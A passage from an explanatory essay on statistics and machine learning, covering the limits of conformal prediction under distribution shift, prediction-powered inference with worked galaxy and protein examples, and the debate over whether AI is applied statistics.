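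The coverage guarantee is also an average over cases. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of healthy people and 50% of sick people. In a population where 10% are sick, overall coverage is 90.5%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee even though the sets miss the right answer for half of the sick people. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution.

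If doctors use the same sets in a hospital where half the patients are sick, coverage drops to 72.5%, because the new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this failure by changing only the mix of diagnoses in a test set. If the hospital knows its mix in advance, it can reweight the calibration examples to match that mix.

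In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) reported a much worse result from a small stress test. He trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in India, and aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on other patients from the same hospital, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from Boston. The comparison was harsh, since the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements and a much smaller share of the patients had the disease. Logistic regression covered 23 of the 97, the same as the number who were sick, so it may have labelled everyone as sick.

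Logistic regression reached 80% at the first hospital, the one low result among five. Sampling variation could explain it, since there were only 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients. Eniolade blames badly estimated probabilities, but the guarantee holds however bad the probabilities are.

Checking whether the data have changed may not help much. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study from the COVID-19 pandemic, standard checks detected a change in all eight prediction tasks, but its measured size was almost unrelated to how far coverage fell.

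### Prediction-powered inference

Conformal prediction is still about individual cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use predictions to answer a statistician's question about a population. Their method suits a scientist who has a few reliable measurements and a great many predictions. For an average, the calculation is the one Arawjo used to correct automatic judges:

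1. Average the model's predictions over the N cases without true labels.
2. On the n cases with true labels, average the prediction minus the truth. This estimates the model's bias.
3. Subtract the bias from the first average.

The 95% interval is the result plus or minus

1.96 √(σ²_error/n + σ²_pred/N)

where σ²_error is the variance of the prediction errors and σ²_pred is the variance of the predictions.

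Suppose an astronomer wants to know what share of galaxies have spiral arms. A model finds them in 27% of 100,000 images. People check another 300 images and find that the model reported spiral arms in 15 galaxies without them and missed them in 6 that had them. The model overcounted by 9 in 300, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
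| Model's predictions alone | 27% | ± 0.3 points |
| The 300 checked images alone | 24% | ± 4.8 points |
| Both together | 24% | ± 3.0 points |

The interval in the first row is very narrow, but it leaves out the model's bias. Combining the two sources is as precise as checking about 785 images without a model.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real data for which they knew the answer. They counted how many true labels they needed to reach a conclusion at the 95% level.

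| Question | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Are chemical modifications of proteins linked to disordered regions? | 316 | 799 |
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 189 | 449 |
| Is a gene's median activity above a given level? | 764 | 900 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? | 21 | 35 |

The protein predictions came from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. In every application, the interval computed from the predictions alone missed the true value.

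More accurate predictions reduce the number of labels researchers need, but noise limits that accuracy. The best models in the Fragile Families Challenge explained about 20% of the variance in school grades. Even with unlimited predictions of that quality and the best weighting, researchers would still need about 80% as many labels to estimate the average grade as they would without predictions.

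The arithmetic is much older than the name, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, without assuming anything about the model that supplies the predictions.

A common mistake in prediction-powered inference is to train the model on the same labelled cases that later correct it. The model then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction is too small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this using house prices at 46,418 locations and a model's predictions. When they made the mistake with 1,000 labelled locations and 1,000 additional training examples, their 90% intervals for the effect of income contained the true value only 51% of the time. With separate data, coverage was close to 90%.

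The labelled cases must also be a random sample of the population, much as Fisher required that chance decide which plot gets which treatment. When Song and colleagues made expensive locations more likely to have labels, every method gave biased results, including ordinary regression on the labelled cases.

Poor predictions can make the interval wider than it would be without them. *PPI++* (2023) corrects this by giving the predictions a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. In one of Song and colleagues' comparisons, the original method did no better than the labelled data alone, while the weighted version narrowed the interval by 8%. In small samples, choosing the weight adds error. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, for normally distributed data with n labels, the weighted version helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth is above 1/√(n − 2), which is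 0.2 for 27 labels.

Researchers are now adapting the method for routine use. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) helps them plan studies, with examples from cell data, an American health survey and photographs of skin. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the method to evaluations that depend on human judgements.

### One field or two?

Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, argues that AI is applied statistics on a large scale. In his account, statistics supplies the ideas and computer science the "brawn". Under his principle "All learning is inference", training a model is estimating parameters, and evaluating it is testing a hypothesis.

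The mathematics supports him on training. Suppose a network gives the correct labels of three pictures probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability it gives to all three labels is their product, 0.36. Training usually minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is the same as maximising the product. This is maximum likelihood, the method Fisher set out in 1922.

But the two traditions can use the same formula to answer different questions. A statistician maximises a likelihood to learn about a parameter, such as the effect of a drug. Hardly anyone wants to know the true value of a network's weight, and Ripley and Breiman both found that very different weights can fit the same data about equally well. Fokoué's claim about evaluation is more accurate about what researchers could do than about what most of them do, as Bean and colleagues' review of benchmark papers showed.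 In Wasserman's example of the normal curves, the computer scientists changed what a solution had to provide, which also counts against the word "brawn".

According to Helland and colleagues, the fields often overlap in practice but have different philosophical foundations. Statisticians start from a family of probability distributions with unknown parameters and use data to learn about those parameters, while machine learning researchers develop algorithms that learn to predict or decide. This contrast fits the fields' different aims, but it is uneven because it compares the philosophy of one field with the practical work of the other. Machine learning has its own foundations in the work of Valiant and Vapnik, which concern what can be established from a finite sample. Helland and colleagues also describe three modes of inference within statistics, each with its own interpretation of uncertainty.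 If one field can include all three, different foundations are not enough to make statistics and machine learning separate fields.

Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling: the three cultures*, add to Breiman's two cultures a hybrid one that uses machine learning to estimate causal effects, collect data and test theories. To estimate the effect of a treatment, for example, researchers may train one model on treated people and another on untreated people. If a treated patient scored 7 on a health measure and the model for untreated people predicts 5 for that patient, the estimated effect is 2. Averaging the estimated effects over all patients gives the average effect. Daoud and Dubhashi argue that when the hybrid approach is taken to its limit, the distinction between prediction and inference "melts away".

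The difference remains in this example. Nobody can observe how the treated patient would have done without treatment, so no test set can check the predicted 5. The estimate is valid only if treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable, and accurate predictions within each group don't show that they are. Daoud and Dubhashi chose their cases to show that the hybrid culture exists, and they accept that it is not the default in science.

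Wasserman had warned that statisticians risked irrelevance because several active topics were "virtually ignored in Statistics". He thought each field had something the other needed, and that machine learning perhaps lacked the statisticians' emphasis on uncertainty. Statisticians have since taken up at least one of these topics, how to combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Prediction-powered inference does this, and three of the four people who wrote the 2026 guide to it work in biostatistics departments. Wasserman also thought that machine learning researchers, once "somewhat unaware" of mainstream statistics, were by then doing advanced research in it. He remembered the earlier period much as Friedman did, but he attributed the change to the speed of a field with constant deadlines and did not mention noise.
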